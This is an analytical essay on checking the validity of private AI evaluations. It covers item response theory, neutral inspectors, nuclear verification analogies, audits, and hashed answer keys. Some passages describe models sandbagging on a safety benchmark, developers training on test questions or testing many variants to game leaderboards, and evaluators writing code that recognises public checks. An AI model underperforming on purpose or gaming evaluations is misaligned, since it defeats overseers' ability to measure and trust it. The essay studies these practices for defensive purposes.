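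Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families when they calculated uncertainty, so that a large family wouldn't count as many independent data points. Wang and colleagues left out one organisation at a time and found that their near-zero correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find faulty questions. That seems a sensible target for a meta-evaluation too, although it is far more than most evaluators would test.

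The reference models also need to differ in ability. If the institute's questions are so hard that every model is guessing, the scores differ only by luck, however many models there are.

### Finding questions that don't fit

A checker who sees the result for each question can look for questions that behave differently from the rest. The usual tool is item response theory, which school examiners have used for decades. It assumes that each model has some underlying ability $\theta$. In the two-parameter version, the probability that the model answers question $j$ correctly is

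$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

The parameter $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The parameter $a_j$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the response matrix.

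Here are three invented questions of equal difficulty ($b=0$), answered by a weak model ($\theta=-1$) and a strong one ($\theta=1$):

| Question | Discrimination $a$ | Weak model correct | Strong model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound virology question | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| Question about something unrelated | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| Virology question with a wrong answer key | −1 | 73% | 27% |

The unrelated question has a nearly flat curve, because knowing virology hardly helps. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, a flat curve implies that even some very able models failed the question. The question with the wrong key has a curve that slopes downwards, since the models that know the right answer are the ones that lose the point. (Multiple-choice tests often need a third parameter for lucky guesses, which the table leaves out.)

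This works well on public benchmarks. Truong and colleagues applied a simpler, related method to nine of them, flagging questions whose results don't rise and fall with those of the other questions. People, including doctors and a native Thai speaker, then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the best case, 84 percent of the flagged questions had real flaws. For one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a numeral and so removed the correct option.

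Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys using 114 models and about 21,000 questions. For each question they compared two explanations of the results, one in which very able models almost always agree with the key and one in which they almost never do. Of the 200 questions that best fitted the second explanation, 95 percent had wrong keys, according to another AI model. They relied on that model because people couldn't review so many questions, but it may share the tested models' mistakes.

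This method suits a private test because it needs only the pattern of right and wrong answers. The institute could run it on its own questions before anyone challenged them. It might have caught some of the errors in FrontierMath.

But Land and Bikel's method needs many models. Of the 100 questions it ranked as most suspicious, 98 percent had wrong keys when it used all 114 models, 90 percent when it used 29, and 71 percent when it used seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that estimates for individual questions can be very unstable even with far more models. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the discrimination of those questions again in the other. On one benchmark, the questions kept only 28 percent of their original discrimination. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this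 to 68 percent.

The checker could also test whether the hidden test and an open virology test measure the same ability. Desai and colleagues did this for pairs of public benchmarks. They held out a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, first assuming that each model has a single ability and then assuming that it has a separate ability for each benchmark. If the second assumption predicts the held-out results clearly better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. Desai and colleagues warn that the method assumes each benchmark measures a single ability, so a bad fit is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a fault.

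An odd result can also come from the reference models. If one refuses every question about viruses, sound questions may look faulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check for a similar problem by instructing models to be extremely cautious on only some of the questions in a safety benchmark. The altered models failed easy questions while passing hard ones, a pattern that is improbable for any single level of ability. The check caught at least 80 percent of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10 percent of normal models. A model that sandbagged without being told to might do so more subtly.

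The statistics can't show why a question stands out. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a wrong answer key looks the same as a correct key on a trick question that the best models get wrong.

### Why a few planted questions are so hard to find

Suppose five of the institute's 500 questions secretly serve another purpose. As in the vehicle test, they can barely change a total, and they affect correlations even less. If the reference models' totals on the other 495 questions typically vary by about 50 points, and the models answer the five planted questions as if by tossing a coin, the planted questions add random variation of only about 1.1 points. A correlation of 0.8 with an open test would fall to 0.7998, a drop too small to detect with any realistic number of reference models.

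Results for each question improve the checker's chance of finding the planted questions, but the chance is still not good. If a test of discrimination wrongly flags 5 percent of sound questions, it will flag about 25 of them, and the checker will have to tell the planted questions apart from those. The checker could instead look for questions that the same models get right, since a model that recognises one camouflaged tank may recognise the others, but this search would also turn up many accidental matches. The 500 questions form 124,750 pairs. If ten models each have an even chance of answering any question correctly, two unrelated questions have a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing the same pattern of right and wrong answers. About 120 pairs would therefore match by accident, while the five planted questions form only ten pairs.

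More models would reduce these coincidences, but they wouldn't help if the planted questions behaved just as the declaration predicts. In the vehicle test, better image-recognition models would probably also be better at spotting camouflaged tanks, so those five pictures could have high discrimination and look like some of the best items in the test. A response matrix wouldn't reveal their hidden purpose, because it doesn't record what the evaluator wants to learn from them.

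### What the checks cost in secrecy

Each check requires the institute to release something different:

| Check | What the checker sees | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups | One total for each reference model | How hard the test is for those models |
| Convergent and discriminant evidence | The same totals, plus scores on open tests | Little more, since the open scores are public |
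| Item response models | Right or wrong for every numbered question | Which questions each model fails, but not their text |
| Finding out why a question stands out | The question, its key and some answers | That question's secrecy |

Ten totals between 0 and 500 carry at most about 90 bits, while the full matrix for ten models can carry 5,000. With enough models, the matrix could help someone confirm a guess about the questions, even though it doesn't contain them. If the company suspected a certain exam question was in the test, it could give that question to the same reference models and look for a column with the same pattern. Ten models would produce many false matches, but 80 might produce almost none if they answered consistently.

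Running the statistics inside an enclave and releasing only the number of suspicious questions could reduce this risk. Truong and colleagues report that their calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of around 1,000 questions. The reference models would take much longer to run, and they would have to run inside the enclave too, so that their owners don't see the questions. That favours models whose weights anyone can download. If none of those is as capable as the company's newest model, the checker will have little evidence about the hardest questions, which may determine whether the company can release that model.

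The institute could also publish its own validity studies. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content secret while making its design public, and cite the SAT, the American college admissions test, as a precedent. The SAT's owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. The institute should not check its biology test against real outcomes in this way, because that would mean waiting to see which models help someone build a weapon. The nearest substitute would be a supervised study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with help from different models, but such studies are slow and expensive, so the institute might be able to test only three or four models.

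## Who may inspect a private evaluation, and who checks the inspectors?

If the company's engineers check the biology test by running reference models through it, the institute has to worry that the engineers' software copies the questions, but if the institute runs the checks itself, the company has to take its word for the results. Harack and colleagues compare this to the old political problem of "Who watches the watchers?". An evaluation needs checking because it could be a cover for espionage, but so could the software that checks it, and so could whatever checks that software, with no obvious end to the chain.

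Harack and colleagues suggest that mutual verification among competent parties "may be sufficient" to show that every tool in the system is true to purpose. They offer this as an aspiration and don't work through an example.

The idea is partly right, because a state doesn't need anyone else to vouch for a tool it wrote itself. From its own point of view, the chain ends once that tool has examined its rival's test. But the tool has to run on the rival's secret questions, and the rival will want to know what it does with them. If the state publishes the tool's code, the rival can check it and the chain ends there, but the rival can also use the code to prepare a test that will pass the inspection. If the state keeps the code secret, the rival needs another tool to examine it, which raises the same problem.

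Mutual checking seems to be enough only if it eventually reaches something both sides can examine completely, or a person both sides believe. It also does little for countries that lack experts to examine anyone's tools.

### Neutral inspectors

Harack and colleagues first suggest finding inspectors whom both sides will believe. Inspectors from a neutral state or institution might be allowed to see more than a rival would. The procedure they outline is meant mainly for examining a state's models and code, but it could be used for the biology test with few changes.

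The two sides would set up a data centre, ideally in a neutral country, and both would monitor its hardware, staff and physical security. For very sensitive work, they could disconnect it from outside networks. Automated checks would come first, followed by a human inspector if the results were unclear or either side raised a challenge. The inspector would see only what the material's owner had agreed to show. In this case, that might be the 500 questions, the answer key and the scoring code.

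The inspector could then report one bit, a yes or a no, for each judgement. Harack and colleagues leave the transmission method to future work, but suggest using several channels at once, perhaps including flags that both sides can see from outside the building. An inspector who makes 20 judgements can send any of about a million messages, which is enough for a bribed inspector to give the company useful hints about the questions. The parties should therefore agree on a short list of judgements beforehand.

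An inspector's memory can't be wiped after an inspection as a computer's can, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning inspectors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, inspectors might have to live and work at an isolated site for years, though Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations. The milder ban is probably enough for a biology test, because the institute can replace its questions every year or two, more easily than a state can repaint its tanks.

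Microsoft and Huawei have set precedents by letting governments examine sensitive material, such as source code, in tightly controlled rooms. An oversight board checks the inspectors at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain and publishes annual reports.

Inspectors could also interview the people who wrote the test. Baker and colleagues list interviews and whistleblower programmes among the ways to verify AI agreements, and note that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing is therefore less likely to expose hidden questions, because one person can write five of them without telling anyone.

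### How much can an inspector find?

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of which serve an undeclared purpose, and an inspector reads 100 at random. The chance that the inspector reads at least one of the 20 is

$$1-\binom{980}{100}\Big/\binom{1000}{100}\approx 0.88.$$

If only two questions serve the undeclared purpose, the chance falls to 19 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the inspector would have to read 684 questions.

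The inspector also has to recognise such a question on reading it. This table shows the chance of catching at least one after reading 100 of the 1,000:

| Off-purpose questions | Inspector recognises all of them | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 2% |

A confined inspector has little reason to read only a sample. Reading all 1,000 questions at three minutes each would take 50 hours. Sampling makes sense when each opened question loses its secrecy, but confinement is meant to prevent that. An inspector who reads every question can miss an off-purpose one only by failing to recognise it, though this limit can be severe. An inspector who recognises one off-purpose question in ten would have only a 19 percent chance of catching at least one of the two.

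Inspectors have the most trouble recognizing a problem in the cases that matter most. A neutral inspector of the vehicle test would never have seen the new camouflage pattern, because the testing state keeps it secret, and a picture of a tank looks normal in a test about vehicles. The rival state's experts would be more likely to notice something odd, but they are the people the testing state least wants to show its questions to.

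The parties can at least measure how good an inspector is. Airports test their X-ray screeners by showing them images of fake weapons, and a neutral body could similarly mix decoy questions into the set. If an inspector caught 15 out of 20 decoys, the true recognition rate for questions like those would probably be between 53 and 89 percent. This partly answers the question of who checks the inspectors, because counting caught decoys requires much less trust than judging an inspector's opinions. However, somebody has to write the decoys, and a spy's questions may be more subtle. The neutral body would also have to count false alarms, since an inspector could catch every decoy by objecting to every question.

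### Comparing several evaluators' tests

Harack and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require any party to reveal its questions to the others. Several parties would each build a private test of the same declared property and compare the results. If the results diverged, the parties would investigate further and might eventually call in human inspectors.

Suppose three institutes test the company's model on virology. Two report that it is worse than a typical virologist, and the third reports that it is better. If chance can't explain the gap, either one of the tests doesn't match its declaration or the declarations are too loose. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle the disagreement, because the two institutes that agree might have made the same mistake.

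Agreement between the institutes is hard to interpret because their checks may share weaknesses. Harack and colleagues give an example of two safeguards, one of which a cheat can beat 20 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. If the safeguards are independent, the cheat beats both only 1 percent of the time, since $0.2\times0.05=0.01$, but if every trick that beats the stronger safeguard also beats the weaker one, the figure is 5 percent.

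Evaluators can easily share weaknesses of this kind. They may hire from the same small group of virologists, take questions from the same textbooks, or use the same AI model to grade answers. If each of three institutes independently has a 20 percent chance of missing a fault, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the fault comes from something they all rely on, in which case none of them would notice it. Then all three will miss it nearly 11 percent of the time. Adding more institutes that rely on the same thing can't bring this below 10 percent.

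They may also share an interest. States that certify their own models may all prefer lenient tests, and the results could then agree because every test is too easy to pass. Agreement is most convincing between parties who would gain from opposite results, such as the company's home government and a rival state that wants the model off the market. Even that agreement wouldn't expose a hidden purpose that barely affects the score, like the one in the vehicle test.

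The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be a natural place to make such comparisons. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members met in San Diego in 2025 and agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their results and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They didn't settle what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. An outsider can't rerun a private test, but another institute could write a new one from the same declaration and see whether it gave a similar result. This would also test whether the declaration was specific enough.

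### What nuclear inspectors do about rigged instruments

Nuclear arms control has a closely related problem. When a country promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors want to measure the warhead's radiation to confirm that it is real, but the full measurements could reveal its design. The usual proposal is an "information barrier", a closed device that takes the measurements and shows only whether the object passed or failed.

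The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and checking this is called certification. The inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to report a pass, and checking that is called authentication. Each side would like to be the last to examine the device in private. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that a host that opens a device to look for leaks also has an excellent opportunity to tamper with it. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly disassembling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses.

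MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way to satisfy both sides. The two countries design the device together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host then certifies several finished copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and examine. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

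Random selection makes cheating risky. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors take one home, and their examination always reveals tampering. To succeed, the host needs the copy in use to be rigged and the copy the inspectors take home to be clean. It does best by rigging five, which works 28 percent of the time, since $\tfrac{5}{10}\times\tfrac{5}{9}\approx0.28$. If the inspectors take three copies home, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance of success falls to 13 percent.

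The same method can protect the host. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspectors supply several copies and the host takes apart all but two, which the parties then use interchangeably. If the inspectors had rigged one of ten copies, the host would have an 80 percent chance of taking it apart.

A Princeton protocol for warhead inspections uses random choice in the measurement itself. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the host loads each of two detectors with a kind of negative of the result that a real warhead should produce. Just before the test, the inspector randomly assigns one detector to a reference warhead and the other to the warhead under inspection. A host trying to pass off a fake could load one detector with a negative that matches the fake, but it would have to guess which detector the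 inspector would assign to the fake, and it would be wrong half the time.

Norway and the United Kingdom built an information barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered device that reports only whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The team tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, to see which version would be easier to authenticate. After eight years of work, the two governments still called the device a research tool and said it would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

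Their 2010 exercise, in which Norwegian inspectors visited a mock weapons facility in Britain, was less successful. According to a UK government (2012) presentation, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. It wouldn't show the inspectors plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made, and it described the facility in ambiguous language. The inspectors left without fully understanding the facility and couldn't tell whether material might leave by another route. Someone inspecting the biology test could have similar trouble if the institute showed them the questions but not the scoring code, or wouldn't explain who receives the results.

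### What carries over to AI evaluations

Some of this is easier with software. Anyone can confirm that two copies of a program are identical by comparing their hashes, so the parties don't need to choose among copies at random. Joint design also works well for the code that presents and scores the questions. The 2026 enclave pilot did not meet the ban on black boxes, since parts of Google's code went unexamined.

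The chips are harder to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital circuits physically, because their features are too small. The paper avoids this problem by using an analogue device, which could tell a fake made of depleted uranium from highly enriched uranium, but users have to change the physical circuit to measure something different. An AI evaluation can't switch to analogue circuits, because large models need the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues say that techniques for examining a finished chip's whole structure may exist, but would destroy the chip. The parties could examine a few chips chosen at random and use the rest. Even then, according to Baker and colleagues, checking that a scanned chip matches its published design is an unsolved research problem.

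A more basic difference is that both sides know exactly how the nuclear inspection device works, and only the warhead is secret. In a private evaluation, the questions are part of the measuring instrument, and they are secret too. The nuclear approach ends the chain of checks by making the instrument completely open. The institute can do this with its code but not with its questions.

Random selection can help with checking the questions. In a cryptographic method called "cut and choose", one party prepares more items than it needs, and the other opens a random portion before using the rest. The institute could write 2,000 questions and commit to them. A random draw would then put 1,000 into the test and open the other 1,000 to the company. If two of the 2,000 questions had a hidden purpose, the company would have a 75 percent chance of seeing at least one. A spy who needed all five camouflage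 pictures in the test would succeed only about 3 percent of the time.

The opened questions won't be used in the test, so the people most likely to recognise a suspicious one can read them. In the vehicle test, the rival state's camouflage experts could look at the opened half. Planting the pictures would therefore risk showing the rival the pattern the testing state wanted to protect, which should discourage the testing state from doing it.

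This method requires the institute to write twice as many questions and lose half of them. The company could also use the opened half to train its model for the other half. If the questions contain dangerous knowledge about viruses, only people with clearance should read them, so trusted inspectors are needed again. The method is based on an analogy with nuclear inspection and cryptography and has not been tested for AI evaluations, but it seems promising for rival states that have the resources to write many questions.

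### Accreditation and audits

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish between trusting another state and being confident of catching it if it cheats. A state can have either without the other, and both countries warn that familiarity can lead inspectors to confuse the two. The distinction is useful for judging institutions that vouch for testers, because a good reputation may create more trust than confidence.

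In many industries, an accreditation body examines testing laboratories and certifies that they are competent. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to validate any test method it has developed and, where possible and appropriate, to compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another under international agreements. This is a working example of the mutual checking that Harack and colleagues hope for.

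A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can test itself on samples with a known amount of lead, and it seldom has a reason to hide its method from everyone. AI evaluators have no comparable sample for checking a test of whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. Accrediting them could probably catch careless work, such as an unchecked answer key, but would be much less likely to catch a competent institute that had deliberately planted a few questions.

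Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and one of Harack's co-authors, formally launched AVERI in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarises its founding idea as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information.

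Whether such an audit would examine a private test depends on who wrote it. If the company cites its own private evaluation as evidence that its model is safe, an auditor verifying that claim has good reason to examine the evaluation, and doing so would be a meta-evaluation. If the institute wrote the test, an audit of the company wouldn't normally cover it, and someone would have to audit the institute separately.

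Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a February 2026 workshop about a more commercial system. Governments would set safety goals and license independent organisations to verify that AI products meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit, expects competition among these verifiers to produce a "race to the top" in evaluation quality. But if companies can choose their own verifier, the one with the easiest test may win the most customers, and if the test is private, outsiders may take a long time to notice. A government could guard against this by making licences conditional on checks of the verifiers' tests, for instance by having every verifier test the same reference models.

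AVERI also argues for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models, a case that Brundage discussed with the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). It would be valuable to audit evaluators in the same way. If a dishonest buyer picks out the questions that a model gets wrong, the questions themselves won't look suspicious. But an auditor with access to the buyer's records could ask to see the full pool of 10,000 questions, and ask who chose the final 500 and whether that person had already seen the model's answers.

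## What happens when the checks are public and people prepare for them?

Auditors, inspectors and automated tools all follow some procedure, and people who know it can prepare for it. A company that knows which questions are in the biology test can train its model on them, and a dishonest institute that knows how the company will check those questions can write a falsified test that passes the check. "Teaching to the test" can mean either a model owner preparing a model for a known evaluation or an evaluator preparing an evaluation for a known meta-evaluation.

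Researchers have studied the first case in detail. There seem to be no experiments on the second, so any estimate of how well evaluators would do if they prepared has to start from what model owners have done.

### How model owners prepare for known tests

The simplest way to prepare a model is to train it on the questions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch. Each model's training text included between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a public set of competition mathematics problems. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

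The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Making the models choose their words more randomly also removed most of the gain. The figure of 100 copies may not apply to leading models, because the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters and larger models in the experiment benefited more from the same number of copies. Truong and colleagues cite a result for a much larger model, GPT-4, which solved all ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

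Deliberately preparing a model for public benchmarks can take little data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 13,700 examples, which included three copies each of six whole benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2 percent, so the contaminated model got more than half of that improvement with about 1 percent of the data.

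An owner can also get a better score without seeing any questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score and rank. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

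Arena, which runs the site, replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is true, but a provider that picks its best score exploits that error. The margins that Singh and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so the best score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena argues that this advantage shrinks as users cast new votes after a model's release, and estimates it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues suggest a larger effect, but the figures they give from their simulation are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena also objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study doesn't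 establish how much Meta gained. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect a public emissions test. According to a 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Bucknall and colleagues quote, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs closely matched the published federal test procedure. When they indicated that no test was under way, the software let the emission controls underperform. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have detected the test so precisely without detailed knowledge of the procedure. An AI developer may not need a detector, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

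### How much of this applies to evaluators?

An evaluator could copy Volkswagen's method almost directly. Suppose a public suite of checks runs the evaluator's scoring code on a completed answer key, a blank sheet and some random guesses. The evaluator could write code that passes every check by recognising these inputs and scoring them correctly, but still marks down one company's model in the real test.

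Trying many versions would be even easier for an evaluator than it was for Meta. Meta needed Arena's users to score its variants, but an evaluator can run a public suite on its own computers as often as it likes without anyone knowing. If each draft of a falsified evaluation has an independent 30 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven drafts passes is

$$1-0.7^7\approx0.92.$$

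This assumes a draft that passes in private will also pass the official check. If that check uses newly chosen questions or reference models, an earlier pass may have been luck, and practice will help less.

The results on memorisation are a weaker guide. The small models failed when researchers changed the wording or the numbers, and code that recognises only the exact inputs of a public check would fail in the same way. But a programmer can anticipate small changes and write code that tolerates them, so it would be unwise to rely on prepared evaluations being as fragile as memorised answers.

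Honest evaluators may prepare for the checks too. An institute might fix every fault that the public suite detects and neglect faults that the suite doesn't test for. Its test would then pass the checks and still be poor.

Some checks work almost as well once they are public. If an open program adds up the same 500 grades as the institute's code, the totals should match whether or not the institute expected the comparison. A component swap also remains largely effective because it runs the private code on the institute's real questions. Code that behaves well only on the known open questions would produce the gap the swap is designed to find. The procedure for randomly opening half of a committed set of questions can also be public, because nobody knows in advance which questions the draw will open. A public suite should rely mainly on checks like these and as little as possible on a fixed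 list of inputs.

### The case for public checks

Harack and colleagues defend public checks on the ground that getting around them would take effort and money.

Public checks also let outsiders find mistakes. While scoring their models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a fault in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open program for testing language models. When they gave it MATH's own reference solutions, the program marked only about 70 percent of them correct. They worked with its developers to raise that to 100 percent, and they warn that some mathematics scores calculated with the program before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. Feeding in the correct answers is among the easiest checks for a dishonest evaluator to prepare for, but in this case it exposed an honest mistake.

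Singh and colleagues' criticism of Chatbot Arena also relied partly on data that the site had published. In its reply, Arena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before a model's release, it would mark that model's score as "provisional" until users had cast another 2,000 votes. The organisation, which has also used the name LMArena, states in its *Leaderboard Policy* that it has publicly logged all changes to its ranking method since September 2025.

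A public suite would also hold everyone to the same standard. With private checks, a state could be strict with its rivals' tests and lenient with its allies'. Chatbot Arena shows that unequal knowledge of the rules can cause trouble even when nobody intends it. Singh and colleagues found no academic groups testing private models there and inferred that only some providers knew they could. Arena says that any provider may test private models and that it published this policy in March 2024.

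### How much is a pass worth?

An invented example shows how preparation affects the value of a public check. Suppose evaluators submit 1,000 evaluations, of which 100 are false, and that 95 percent of the honest ones pass. If nobody prepares, 30 percent of the false ones pass. The share of passing evaluations that are false is then

$$\frac{0.10\times0.30}{0.10\times0.30+0.90\times0.95}\approx3.4\%.$$

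A pass has reduced the chance that an evaluation is false from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The table shows what happens if preparation raises a false evaluation's chance of passing to 90 percent:

| Who prepares? | False evaluations that pass | Share of passes that are false | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No falsifiers | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Half of them | 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
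| All of them | 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

If every falsifier prepares, the checker learns almost nothing from a pass. More than four out of five of the evaluations that fail will then have been conducted honestly, so the suite mainly inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong.

The table keeps the number of false evaluations the same, but the expense of preparing might deter some people from cheating. Suppose half of the would-be falsifiers submit honest evaluations instead, and the other half prepare. Then 45 of the 50 false evaluations pass, along with about 903 of the 950 honest ones, and 4.7 percent of passes are false. Nearly all of this improvement comes from deterrence, since only 5 percent of the submitted evaluations were false before the checks. So the cost of circumvention matters mainly if it is high enough to deter people.

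Nobody seems to have measured that cost, and Harack and colleagues don't estimate it. Suppose the work takes two engineers three months and costs $150,000. A small testing firm that hoped to earn $200,000 from a biased evaluation might decide the risk wasn't worth it. For a state that wanted to know whether a rival could recognise its tanks, the expense would be negligible. The evaluator could also reuse the work on later tests, or sell it. Changing the checks could make falsifiers start again, but the people who run the suite would have to pay for new ones, and honest evaluators would have to retest their evaluations.

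A public check can also limit a falsifier, however much money it has. In the earlier example of a component swap, the checker had an 80 percent chance of noticing a manipulation of about 60 questions out of 500. An institute that knew this might manipulate only 20 questions to lower its risk of being caught, but that would move the score by at most four percentage points. This limit is useful if the institute wants to make a dangerous model look harmless. It doesn't help against the five camouflage pictures, which never needed to affect the score.

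### Publishing the method and hiding the questions

Harack and colleagues recommend in their Appendix C that the parties build the verification infrastructure in the open, perhaps rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but keep at least some of the test data secret. The 2026 enclave pilot followed much of this pattern, using public software to manage the exchange of secret prompts.

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and combining the marks. The design consists of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They argue for private content and public design, and compare five cases:

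| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Live questions are secret | Specifications and validity studies are public | Made for people, who remember far less than an AI model can |
| NIST's test of face recognition | Images are secret, often even after the test | Protocols and detailed results are public | Outsiders can see only some details of the tasks |
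| SEAL, run by Scale AI | Questions are secret | Methods are partly public | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | Users keep supplying new prompts | Ranking method is public | Providers can adapt models to the ranking method |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost everything is public | Fully documented | Models can train on the questions |

Secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to dismiss. Scale AI, for example, sells training data and also writes questions for SEAL. If the two are similar, its customers' models may have an unfair advantage, but outsiders can't check because they can't see either one.

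Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about the scoring rule. They define the marking and combining rules as content, which they want to keep private, but they also list scoring criteria among the parts of the design that evaluators should publish. For a meta-evaluation, publishing the rule is probably better, because hidden scoring code could give extra weight to the camouflage pictures. Model owners could then prepare for the rule, but knowing it helps them little if it awards one point for each correct answer. Publishing would be riskier if an owner could satisfy the rule by flagging every case as dangerous.

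Another compromise is to use randomness. Truong and colleagues describe a model by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer rewards workers for several kinds of performance. The employer announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose between them at random, so workers have to spread their effort. In the model, this can work better than any fully transparent scheme if the workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about their own strengths.

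A meta-evaluation suite could similarly publish 50 checks and run ten of them at random. If a falsified evaluation would pass 45 of the checks and fail the other five, the chance that it avoids all five is

$$\binom{45}{10}\Big/\binom{50}{10}\approx0.31.$$

Running all 50 checks would certainly catch it, but each check takes time and may reveal something about the questions. The parties could also keep the checks secret until the evaluator has committed to its test, but each check could surprise evaluators only once.

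### Hashed answer keys

A different compromise is to publish the questions and hide the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes this for subjects such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary benchmark's answer key would be a handy guide for terrorists. The procedure works like this:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer together with its question and send an auditor the readable questions and the hashed answers.
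2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. They answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, or for which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.

Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and looking for matches. The auditor can check that the experts agree without ever seeing a readable answer.

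The company could read every question and see whether the test contained camouflage pictures or irrelevant trivia, and the hashes would prevent the institute from quietly changing the answer key. But this method works only for questions with one exact answer, such as a chemical's standard name, because a right answer with a slightly different spelling wouldn't match the hash.

The answers must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker could still find the answer to a question with five options within five minutes. If the answer were on a list of 10,000 chemicals, one core would need about a week, but 1,000 cores would need only ten minutes. An attacker could shorten the search further by using an AI model to rank the answers and trying the most likely ones first. Bricman accepts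 that someone with unlimited resources would succeed, so he aims to make such attacks expensive enough to be unattractive.

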